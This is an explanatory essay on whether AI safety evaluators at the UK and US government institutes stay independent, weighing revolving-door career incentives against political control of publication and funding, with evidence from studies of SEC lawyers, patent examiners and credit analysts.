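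The institute also offers large amounts of computing power, early access to models and the chance to publish. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he moved partly because coordination on AI was important and under-resourced. Two years later, in *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he called it his favourite job to date. He had expected to give up technical safety research for policy advice, because he thought most worthwhile research needed a company's resources. He now thinks he was wrong, partly because of his "AI lab blinders". He wrote that safety teams inside companies choose from a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly out of groupthink. His account supports the view that company researchers can become independent evaluators, but it also suggests that they bring company assumptions with them and need time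 to lose them.

### Departures and vacancies

The institute doesn't appear to publish a turnover rate, so evidence on how long people stay is patchy. Its top posts have changed often. Adam Beaumont replaced Oliver Ilott as head around September 2025, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported, and Henry de Zoete replaced Beaumont within a year. Irving left in 2026 for family reasons, and Leung moved to a part-time role as vice-chair that autumn.

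Some staff have found the work hard to bear. Lee Won-ji's *Are We Making a Monster?* (2026), an article about a Financial Times story in the Korean newspaper ETNews, reported that several of the institute's employees had taken leave because of mental strain.

In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's recruitment board had eight listings. At least four were only "expressions of interest", including one for research director. By November its careers page showed no open technical posts. Few vacancies could mean that staff stay, or that the institute has no money to hire more.

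### The argument from motive

Many evaluators accepted much less money than they could have earned elsewhere, and defenders of the institutes take this as a sign that the evaluators care about the risks. For example, Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its value was expected to reach $900 billion. Hogarth told the New York Times, in a report reprinted by The Star, that selling was "expensive" but right.

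The evaluator in the worked example turned down £260,000 to earn £110,000. Someone who gives up £150,000 a year for the work is unlikely to suppress a serious finding for an expected gain of £22,500. But a person who never had a company offer has made no such sacrifice, and someone on a two-year "tour of duty" may accept the low pay because they expect it to lead to a better job.

People who care about AI risk can also want to work for an AI company. A researcher who believes that Anthropic or Google DeepMind is the best place to make AI safe can move there without feeling that she has changed sides. Even if she isn't thinking about a job, she may trust the company's account of a flaw because she believes in its intentions. People who fear one kind of disaster may also test for it thoroughly while neglecting harms that interest them less.

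Former company staff can be severe critics, so a company background doesn't guarantee loyalty. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned in September 2026 that advanced AI could threaten humanity by the end of the decade (IBTimes UK's *'Gambling With Our Lives'* (2026)). Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research non-profit, argues that AI companies often ignore safety protocols that other industries have long had. But neither speaks as a government evaluator, and journalists have little reason to write about former employees who left on good terms.

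Most of the senior people who left the UK institute moved to other public or non-profit work. Beaumont returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ, Irving is starting a non-profit research organisation, and Wallich works for another non-profit. This fits the argument from motive but counts against Che's argument, because the prospect of a company job can only motivate people who want one.

### Who sees good work

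Che's regulator works harder because a future employer will notice. For an AI evaluator, that depends on whether future employers see her findings. In the earlier example with two competitors, a critical finding left the evaluator £4,500 better off, because she gained more at the competitors than she lost at the company she tested. If the finding stays private, the competitors don't learn of it and she loses £22,500.

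The company an evaluator tested sees her work and may admire her skill at finding the flaw, but it has no reason to reward her for making the flaw public. It could happily hire an evaluator who found its worst weakness and told nobody else. The skill hypothesis therefore explains how hard evaluators search more convincingly than how openly they report.

Career rewards could also affect which tests evaluators choose. Chicago Booth Review's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* (2014) describes the theory that financial regulators write sophisticated rules to improve their CVs. An evaluator with the same motive would prefer technically impressive attacks to simple tests that might matter more. She would also favour cybersecurity, where companies hire many specialists, over subjects such as how chatbots change people's political opinions.

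Publishing would let more employers, and the public, judge an evaluator's work. UK evaluators can publish some of their work, but American evaluators have had less chance to show theirs. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped the US institute from publishing its assessments of models.

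## The view that political control is the larger danger, and its defenders

Trump administration officials, not AI companies, stopped American evaluators from publishing their model assessments in June 2026. People who see political control as the larger danger often cite this first. A company can tempt an evaluator with a job or refuse her access to its next model, while a president's staff can dismiss her director, let her institute's money run out and keep her report from the public.

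Fewer people also have to give in for political pressure to keep a safety flaw hidden. Suppose five evaluators know of a serious flaw, and each has an 80% chance of keeping quiet because they hope for a company job. If they decide independently, the chance that all five keep quiet is 33%. An official who controls publication can hide the flaw with one instruction, whatever the five evaluators want. Real colleagues influence one another, so 33% is probably too low, but a company would still have to win over the whole team.

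Competition between companies also gives evaluators some protection, since a finding that annoys one company may impress its rivals. The White House has no comparable rival, and only an act of Congress or a court ruling can overrule it on what a federal institute publishes.

The opposing view is that evaluators are public employees, and that voters elect a president to direct them. Both sides accept that officials have the power to direct evaluators but disagree about why officials have used it. The US institute's history since early 2025 is the best evidence on this question because no other institute has had so much upheaval.

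### The events in order

| Date | Event | Who stands behind the account | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Plan to dismiss up to 500 staff at the parent agency | Press reports | Whether anyone meant to hit the institute |
| April 2026 | Removal of Collin Burns as director | Commerce Department for the change; press reports for the motive | Why the department chose him and dropped him within days |
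| May 2026 | Deletion of a web page on testing agreements | Press report | Who ordered it, and why |
| June 2026 | Order to stop publishing model reports | Unnamed sources, then letters from members of Congress | Whether the pause has an end date |
| July 2026 | Resignation of Chris Fall as director | Commerce Department, on the record | His reasons |
| October 2026 | Plan to move three senior officials to the White House | One unnamed White House official | Who they are, and whether they moved |
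| November 2026 | Request to report informally to the White House | Two unnamed former officials | Which office, and with what authority |

In February 2025 the US institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had just lost its director, and its parent agency, NIST, had no permanent head. Axios and Bloomberg then reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, according to Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*. Lawfare put the number at 497. The cuts would fall on employees still on probation, which typically lasts a year, and the institute was so new that this included most of its staff.

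The plan could have destroyed the institute even if no one was targeting it. The administration was cutting probationary staff across the government, and at NIST the cuts also threatened the people who run subsidies for semiconductor factories. Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had praised NIST's AI expertise at his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier. The institute survived, and in June 2025 he renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said at the time that "censorship and regulations" had long operated "under the guise of national security", a fairly clear sign to staff that he disapproved of their old mission.

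Burns's removal in April 2026 came during a feud between the administration and his former employer Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its AI without restrictions. AP's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported that on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating it a supply chain risk. Less than two months later the Commerce Department picked Burns, who had also worked at OpenAI, to lead the institute.

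The Washington Post reported that the White House forced Burns out four days into the job after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. In the Commerce Department's version, reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department chose Chris Fall instead. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said that the department had decided to go in a different direction. An earlier version of Mitchell's story said that Burns would leave the institute, which implies that he had already joined it.

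The two accounts disagree about whether Burns had started work and who dropped him, but they agree that the department wanted him and gave him up very quickly. The department gave no reason, but his time at Anthropic was publicly known, so officials presumably knew about it when they chose him. That makes it more likely that the objection came from the White House. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* and NDTV later also gave the Anthropic explanation, but both appear to repeat earlier reports rather than confirm them.

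In May the department removed the part of its website describing agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. It gave no reason, and none appears to have emerged since. Two people familiar with the institute told Transformer that it was still testing new models, so the agreements probably survived. But outsiders lost an official statement of which companies had agreed to be tested.

The instruction to stop publishing came within weeks. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order under which AI companies could voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, from unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, had told the institute to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs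 AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, cited as background the growing worry that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The institute would keep testing models and sharing results within government.

A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, and called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort". Later events have supported the anonymous account. Members of both parties wrote to the administration about it, and the Associated Press reported in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research. The halt was not total, since a joint assessment with the UK's AI Security Institute came out in July. But by then, a pause meant to last while officials implemented an order had gone on for five months.

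Later in June the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company took its Mythos and Fable models offline. The institute appears to have tested one of the models days earlier, but Transformer found that the institute's results had little influence on the decision. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't oversee AI testing. Meanwhile, Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington. Political control can therefore make evaluators irrelevant without interfering in their work, because senior officials and companies talk to each other directly.

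The export controls are also evidence against the idea that politicians will always protect the industry. This administration has mostly left AI companies alone, but it punished one of them severely, twice in four months. A future evaluator might feel pressure to be harsh with a company the president dislikes, as well as lenient with one he likes.

Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after his appointment. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation on the record, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) gave no reason for the resignation, and NDTV noted that the administration had not disclosed one. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. That may be true, but the department did not say so in April, when it announced him as "the next Director" and praised his scientific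 leadership. Axios also reported that the department expected to name a successor in the coming weeks, but it had not done so by early November.

On 5 October the president put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). A week later The Information reported that three senior officials from the institute, which had by then become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), would move to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. Reuters repeated the story in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) but could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment, so the account of the plan rests on one unnamed White House official.

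In the same story, a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the institute jointly six months before, which would be around April. If so, Cairncross had the responsible cabinet secretary's invitation when he told the institute in June to stop publishing. That would weaken the view that the White House seized control of an independent agency. It would also mean that evaluators answered to several political officials at once, and that the public learned of this half a year late.

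On 8 November AP reported that officials at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources, two former government officials, asked not to be named to avoid repercussions for people still working there. ABC News, which carried the story, said critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings in deference to the industry. The reports stopped, which is good evidence of muting, but no one has produced a report whose conclusions an official rewrote.

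Two weeks later, on 23 November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton would also run the White House cyber office until the Senate voted on Kirsten Davies as the new national cyber director. If the October plan still holds, the institute's senior staff would now answer partly to the head of the American intelligence agencies. Clayton's staff know how to handle dangerous information, but intelligence agencies rarely publish what they learn. By the start of December, the administration had not publicly said whom the institute reports to or named a permanent director.

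### The budget as a lever

Congress has to pass a spending act every year to fund NIST, according to a briefing by House Science Committee staff (2026) for a July hearing. The explanatory statement for the 2026 act gives NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million is for the institute (Federal Budget IQ reproduces the wording). An administration that disliked the institute's findings could therefore spend less on it and more on NIST's other AI work while still meeting the $55 million minimum, though there is no sign that the current one has done so.

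Even the institute's supporters find it hard to secure a larger sum. In American budgeting, an authorisation sets up a programme and limits its funding, and an appropriation then supplies the money. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved, by 29 votes to none, a bill that would write the institute into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

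Transformer attributed the difficulty to a rule that a bill can't authorise more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The institute's ceiling was $20 million. Transformer's sources said the rule had stopped the larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them, but the House Science Committee's record lists Obernolte's as withdrawn. Obernolte also dropped an attempt to remove a cap on how many technical experts the institute could hire. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, withdrew an amendment on "reimbursement of loans".

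A third of the institute's 2026 budget, $5 million, is a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) probably announced this loan, as part of $13.8 million split between the Energy and Commerce departments. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, called the award a "one-time grant" in 2024, but Transformer calls it a loan. If the institute has to repay the money out of its ordinary budget, its finances will be even tighter in the years after the loan ends.

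If each evaluator costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and computing, which is a guess, then $5 million pays for 20 people for a year. The institute employs only a few dozen, so losing the loan could remove as many evaluators as a round of dismissals, without anyone having to sign an order. An official who wanted a quieter institute could choose not to ask for replacement money, and the motive would be very hard to prove.

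Still, the institute was short of money before its political troubles began. Congress gave it up to $10 million in 2024, under President Biden, and cut NIST's overall budget by nearly 12% the same year. Stevens told FedScoop then that she and Obernolte had requested an extra $10 million in the last budget round and hadn't got it. Funding has stayed at $10 million in each of the three years to 2026, under two presidents, which looks more like neglect than punishment.

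The 2027 budget is under similar pressure. The House's spending bill would give NIST's research programmes $725 million, $119 million less than in 2026, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Congress had not agreed a full-year budget when the financial year began in October. *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026) reports that it passed a stopgap lasting until 11 December 2026. Evaluators therefore started December with a week or so of assured funding, an acting director and a bill that had not yet become law. People in that position have reason to avoid making enemies, even if no politician threatens them.

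In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other signatories, including universities, safety groups and a software trade association, asked House appropriators to raise funding for NIST's AI work. OpenAI called for a stronger institute in early June, days before news of the publication order. This is some evidence against the theory that companies are behind the institute's decline. OpenAI may have wanted to deal with one technical body instead of several political ones, or thought that a friendly federal tester would help it resist state laws, but it still publicly supported the evaluators while the administration was restricting them.

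### Objections from both parties

On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about the reported order. He sent only a copy to Lutnick, whose department houses the institute, so he evidently thought the decision was the White House's. In the letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he accepted much of the administration's reasoning. He agreed with its efforts to protect critical infrastructure and praised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. He also asked officials to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible".

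Budd mainly argued that published tests are useful. They help researchers and AI companies build on each other's work. They also let businesses take security flaws into account when choosing a model, and the institute had used them to warn American businesses about such flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, sent Lutnick a much angrier letter on 13 August, which the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) released. He demanded the specific justification for removing the institute's leaders, deleting the web page and blocking the reports, and asked for answers by 1 September. No public answer appears to have followed, and in November the White House did not respond to AP's specific questions about the institute.

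Khanna made a strong point that Budd had not. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the institute to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate", but the institute left this subject out of its latest published evaluations, according to press reports that Khanna cited. Publishing whether a chatbot will discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre doesn't help anyone hack a power station, so the security argument for secrecy doesn't apply. However, "as appropriate" leaves officials some discretion, and the institute may have dropped the subject because it had too few staff.

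Khanna also overreached when he asked why the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. He had written earlier in the same letter that Fall resigned, and nobody has shown that Fall was forced out. Two letters are also a small sample of Congress, and both men had reasons besides the evaluators' independence. Budd wanted American companies to benefit from the research, and Khanna wanted to embarrass a rival administration over China. The unanimous committee vote is better evidence that the institute has support in both parties, though that vote was for $20 million instead of $100 million.

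### The case for direction from above

Defenders of political control can argue from democratic responsibility. If a model helps someone shut down hospitals, voters will blame the president, and they can't vote against an evaluator. An elected government that takes the blame has a fair claim to decide who runs the institute and what it releases. Evaluators are experts on what a model can do, but they have no special authority on whether the country should accept the risk, or whether publishing a finding is worth what an enemy might learn from it.

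This argument even offers some support for the removal of Burns. Critics of the revolving door worry about putting company people in charge of testing, and Burns would have overseen tests of both his former employer and its competitors during a bitter dispute between that employer and the government. The administration could have said that it was avoiding a conflict of interest, but it never did. It also didn't treat other staff this way, since Paul Christiano, who came from OpenAI, was still the institute's head of AI safety in July. The usual remedy for a conflict is to keep the person out of decisions about the former employer. If the Post's account is right, the administration objected to one company rather than to company backgrounds in general.

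The security argument for withholding test results is stronger. AP contrasted AI testing with car safety, where the government crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. But a detailed report on how a model finds software flaws, or on which prompts defeat its safeguards, could help an attacker, while nobody can use a crash-test score to cause a crash. The UK's AI Security Institute keeps much of its research private for this reason, and few people call that political interference.

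Trump's June order, as Budd summarised it, told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with AI companies and researchers. If the institute had kept publishing its own cyber results during this work, it could have revealed what the classified tests were meant to protect.

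The security argument can't justify the breadth of the halt. The institute could have published a model's overall results and left out the methods, as the British do, or kept its cyber findings secret while it published on other subjects. The need to write new rules might have been a good reason to stop nearly everything for a few weeks, but it is less convincing after five months, and the White House had not offered another by early November.

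Coordination was also a problem. By June the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency and two or three White House offices were all involved in AI testing or in deciding how to respond to the results. Axios reported that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the June order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing. The White House official who described the October plan to The Information said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI.

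On this view, the events of June are an argument for the October plan. The institute had tested a dangerous model, but others decided what to do about it. Officials inside the White House would at least be present for such decisions. Britain made a similar choice in July, when it moved its own institute to the Cabinet Office. That institute's recruiters treat direct access to the prime minister's office as an attraction, so it is inconsistent to call the same closeness to power a scandal in Washington.

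The British government, however, announced its move in a formal document, so Parliament could question ministers about it. The American arrangement, if AP's sources are right, is informal. The organisation chart would show employees reporting to the head of NIST even though they took direction from the White House, so Congress would have trouble working out whom to ask if a finding disappeared. Moving three senior people would also separate them from the colleagues who run the tests, which might give the White House better advice but leave the institute with less protection.

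The last argument for closeness to the president is money. AP reported that some people expect it to bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more funding, and one of the two officials due to oversee the institute has publicly supported an increase. At the July hearing, Kratsios told Obernolte that the institute "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He said that people with the right skills could easily earn more at a company, and that the government needed money to bring them in for "tours of duty". An official who wanted to cripple the institute would be unlikely to say this to Obernolte, who is trying to give it $100 million.

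Kratsios's support had not brought the institute any new money by November, when AP still put its allocation at $10 million a year. A larger budget would also give the officials who control it more power over the institute. With $100 million and no legal protection, the institute could test far more models, but it would risk losing more if it published findings the White House disliked.

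## Do officials go easier on firms that may hire them?

Economists have tested the career theories on officials whose individual decisions are on record, such as lawyers who sue over false accounts and examiners who grant patents. None of these studies covers AI evaluators, whose institutes are too new and too small to study this way. Officials who later join industry are usually no softer than colleagues who stay, and often stricter, as the skill hypothesis predicts. But when researchers isolate decisions about the firm that later hired the official, they tend to find leniency, as the favour hypothesis predicts.

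### Strict lawyers and busy bank regulators

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices American financial markets, and its lawyers often move to law firms that defend companies against it. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers. Between 1990 and 2007, these lawyers worked on 284 civil cases about false company accounts. About 58% of them stayed at the SEC, 31% joined private law firms and the rest went elsewhere. A journal published the study in 2015 as *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*.

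The researchers measured toughness by how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally. Charging a chief executive is risky for an ambitious lawyer because it antagonises someone with influence. Winning was a poor measure because 93% of the cases ended in a settlement.

Lawyers who left for law firms had much the same results as the others, except that they collected more money in cases where the SEC collected any. The difference was clearer among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers whose future employers were in the middle of the range for such work, those whose employers were in the top quarter had 28% higher damages in their cases, which were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include a charge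 against the chief executive. That fits the skill hypothesis, because these firms have the most use for someone who knows how the SEC builds a case.

These results are less solid than they look. The damages result weakened when the researchers ranked law firms by prestige rather than by number of SEC cases, and the result for chief executives just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. There were also some signs of favours. The link between a specialist employer and criminal proceedings was weaker for lawyers at the Washington headquarters, who had the best access to senior officials. The SEC collected less money when the defence firms employed many of its former lawyers.

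The larger problem is that the SEC doesn't disclose the investigations it drops. If an SEC lawyer did a law firm a favour by never charging its client, the favour would not appear in the data. deHaan and colleagues tried to get round this by looking at scandals with heavy press coverage, in which the SEC could hardly avoid bringing a case. Any favour would then have to take the form of milder charges, and they found no sign of these. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, was still not satisfied, and told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before a case reached court. A favour would be similarly hard to detect if an AI institute did it by leaving a test off its list.

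The researchers also knew the previous jobs of a smaller group of SEC lawyers. Of 195 lawyer-case pairings, 141 involved a lawyer who had come from a law firm, and those cases ended no differently from the rest. This is useful evidence for AI institutes, which recruit from the companies they test. But the researchers didn't separately examine cases against a lawyer's own former firm, where loyalty would be strongest.

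Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used CVs to follow the careers of American bank regulators, more than 35,000 of them according to PBS, and compared periods of heavy and light enforcement in different states. More regulators left when enforcement was intense, although even more joined at those times. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, more should leave when enforcement is slack. The researchers explain the pattern as "regulatory schooling", meaning that banks hire people for what they have learned as regulators, and that knowledge is worth most when regulators are active.

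This evidence is indirect, because the researchers counted moves and did not match them to individual regulators' decisions. A bank in trouble might also hire a former official for her connections at the agency, which would produce the same rise in departures. The data do clearly show that regulators have become harder to keep. Chicago Booth Review reported that 88% of those who started in 1988 were still in regulation three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008, and the most educated regulators left soonest.

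A broader comparison by Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang similarly found that American regulators who later moved to industry issued more enforcement actions and enforced rules more strictly than those who did not. They also oversaw more rules, and more complicated ones, which may explain some of the extra enforcement.

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied what happens when financial firms hire former regulators. Among the 994 listed American firms in their sample, 31% had at least one director or senior executive who had worked at the Federal Reserve or another regulator, according to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. Share prices rose on average when a firm announced such a hire, and the firm's risk fell significantly in the following quarter. Risk fell more when the recruit came from an agency that checks whether banks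 are sound than when they came from one that polices trading. There was no such fall when a firm hired an executive without regulatory experience, or a former regulator from an agency that didn't oversee it.

Firms therefore seem to want former regulators for their knowledge of risk, though a board that had already decided to be more cautious might hire one as part of that plan. In either case, the results concern the firm after the hire, not the official's conduct before it, so they are weak evidence about favours. A bank could hire an official for her expertise and also because she had been lenient with it.

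### Patent examiners and their future employers

The strongest evidence that officials favour possible future employers comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied just over one million patent applications, most of which law firms file on inventors' behalf. Examiners decide whether to grant a patent, and many later join these law firms. After two years an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start on as much as $160,000. Examiners and law firms know who they are dealing with because both names appear on the cover sheet of every letter.

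Patent examiners' approval rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them. An examiner who would normally approve about 67 of every 100 applications would approve 76 to 79 of every 100 from a future employer.

That gap could have innocent explanations, and the researchers worked through them:

- Some examiners are generous to everyone, and some firms write better applications. The researchers allowed for both by comparing the same examiner across firms and the same firm across examiners, and most of the gap remained.
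- Examiners might pick easy applications from firms they like. But the office assigns applications more or less at random within each narrow technical field.
- An examiner might admire a firm's work and want to join it for that reason. If so, the leniency should stop at that firm. In fact examiners who left also approved more applications from other firms in the same postal district as their new employer, by about five percentage points in the strictest comparison.

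The gap for future employers also varied with the business cycle, averaging 7.4 percentage points when private employers were adding few jobs and 16 in years of strong job growth. An examiner's honest opinion of a law firm shouldn't depend on the national job market. Another test used the location of examiners' universities, since people often look for work near where they studied. Examiners who later left the patent office were more generous to firms near their old university, while those who stayed showed no such preference.

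The favours made the patents worse. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common if rough measure of quality. Examiners also narrowed these patents less. They usually add qualifying words to a patent's broadest claim, about 65 on average, but they added roughly 12 to 14 fewer for future employers. Managers were unlikely to notice. The law requires a supervisor to review each decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this review as mostly a rubber stamp.

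On other applications, however, the examiners who left seem to have been better than average. The patents they granted received 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by colleagues who stayed. The researchers couldn't measure whether the hope of a job made examiners work harder in general, and they warn that their results alone don't justify restrictions on where officials may work next. They also don't allege secret deals, and an examiner may be lenient just to avoid annoying a firm he plans to ask for a job.

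### Credit analysts

Analysts at credit-rating agencies such as Moody's work for private companies, but they are in a similar position to officials because they judge the products of banks that might hire them. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who left to work for firms they had rated. It found that, compared with other agencies' ratings, these analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, but not those of the other firms they rated. Market measures of credit quality suggested that the future employers' ratings had become less informative, which is evidence against the idea that the analysts just knew these firms better.

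Tabakovic and Wollmann estimate the rating inflation at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, which is modest. The sample includes only analysts who joined firms they had rated, so it can't show how the average analyst responds to the prospect of a better job.

*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) followed 245 Moody's analysts and 24,406 ratings of securities that banks had built from bundles of loans between 2000 and 2009. About 27% of the analysts went on to a prestigious investment bank that sold such securities, and 13% went to one whose deals they had rated. A separate team at Moody's later corrected the ratings where necessary, so Kempf could measure each analyst's accuracy.

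Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products at the same time were 78% more likely to get a job at one of the banks, a difference of 5.5 percentage points. Kempf tested whether analysts were working harder or were simply more able by looking at events that changed their chances of a bank job, such as sudden growth in the number of positions. She estimated that a one standard deviation rise in the chance of being hired improved accuracy by 38% to 44%. This is the best evidence for the skill hypothesis, because it measures how analysts respond to the prospect of a job, not only which ones leave.

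Kempf also found that some analysts favoured potential employers. Optimism in general didn't improve an analyst's job prospects, but optimism about one bank's deals raised the chance of a job at that bank. According to ProMarket, analysts who moved also became less accurate in rating their future employers' securities during their last year at Moody's.

Her measure is limited because it compares analysts with their colleagues, and the agencies' ratings of these securities were badly inflated before the financial crisis. Even the most accurate analyst in an office could have been far too generous. Similarly, the strictest evaluator at an AI institute might still be too lenient if the whole institute has low standards.

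### Cancer-drug reviewers and the limits of counting

Critics often cite how many officials leave for industry. The physicians Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad produced a well-known figure for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines can be sold in the United States. They identified the medical reviewers of blood and cancer drugs approved between 2006 and 2010 and looked up their later jobs, as Time's *Is the FDA Too Cozy With Drug Companies?* explains. Of the 55 reviewers, 26 had left the agency, and 15 of those 26 (27% of all the reviewers) later worked or consulted for the drug industry, according to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*.

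In *The BMJ*, Bien and Prasad wrote that they were concerned and that the moves raised questions about whether regulators always act in the public interest (quoted in Mezher 2016, *FDA and the Public Interest*). They didn't compare the reviewers' decisions on drugs, so the figure would still be 27% if all 15 had been the strictest reviewers in the agency. A drug company is also an obvious employer for a cancer doctor who knows how drug trials work.

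The 27% share is a useful measure of opportunity, since favours are unlikely where nobody ever moves. But it is approximate, because the researchers relied on public sources such as LinkedIn, and the group is so small that two missed moves would raise the share to 31%.

### How an official can be strict and biased

The findings conflict less than they seem to. In a 2017 draft of her paper, Kempf pointed out that studies tend to find good effects when they include everyone who moved to industry, and capture when they look only at people who had dealt directly with their future employer.

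| Study | Main comparison | Could it reveal a favour to one employer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| deHaan and colleagues | Lawyers who left with those who stayed | Hardly; no lawyer joined a firm he had opposed in a case | As strict or stricter |
| Lucca and colleagues | Heavy with light enforcement | No | More departures under heavy enforcement |
| Shive and Forster | Firms before and after a hire | No | Less risk after the hire |
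| Kempf | Analysts with colleagues, and bank by bank | Yes | More accurate overall, some favours |
| Cornaggia and colleagues | Departing analysts with other agencies | Yes | Inflated ratings for the future employer |
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | The same examiner across firms | Yes | More patents for the future employer |
| Bien and Prasad | None | No | 27% went to industry |

An invented example shows how both results can be true of one person. Suppose an ordinary evaluator reports 60% of the serious flaws that a perfect test would reveal, whichever company she is testing. An ambitious evaluator works harder and reports 75%, but only 50% at the company she hopes to join. If each tests ten companies equally often, including that one, the ambitious evaluator reports 72.5% on average. A researcher who compared the two evaluators' averages would correctly call her strict, and one who compared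 her own results across companies would correctly call her biased. The public would be better off with her than with the ordinary evaluator at nine of the ten companies.

Recent work hasn't produced a general rule. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that the effects of the revolving door vary between agencies. They may also vary within an agency. In *Revolving Elites* (2019), Cox and Thomas judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive and focused on the agency's senior leaders instead. The blog summarises the concern as these leaders absorbing the industry's outlook. None of the large statistical studies tests this, because a director's influence is spread over hundreds of decisions that other people sign.

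### Which conditions the AI institutes share

The studies suggest when favours are likely, and AI institutes share several of those conditions.

**A favour does more damage when there are fewer employers.** Kempf's analysts were almost four times as likely to move soon to a bank whose products they were not rating as to one whose products they were. An AI evaluator rarely has that option, since the companies that pay best are the ones whose models the institute tests. With only three companies in the invented example, the ambitious evaluator's average falls to about 67% if she hopes to join one of them. It falls to about 58%, below her unambitious colleague's average, if she would be happy at two.

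A small job market also makes it more noticeable when an evaluator goes straight from testing a company's model to working there. deHaan and colleagues suggest that SEC lawyers avoided joining firms they had opposed because the move would have attracted public scrutiny. Evaluators might have the same worry, although few outsiders know who tested which model. On balance, a small market favours leniency.

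Like the law firm that deals with a patent examiner, an AI company usually learns what the evaluators found before anyone else does. An evaluator who wants a job there can therefore impress the company by finding a clever attack, but not by publishing it. Moody's published its ratings, so every bank could judge an analyst's accuracy, while only the company whose model failed can judge an evaluator by a private test result. This suggests that evaluators who hope to be hired will search thoroughly but report mildly in public.

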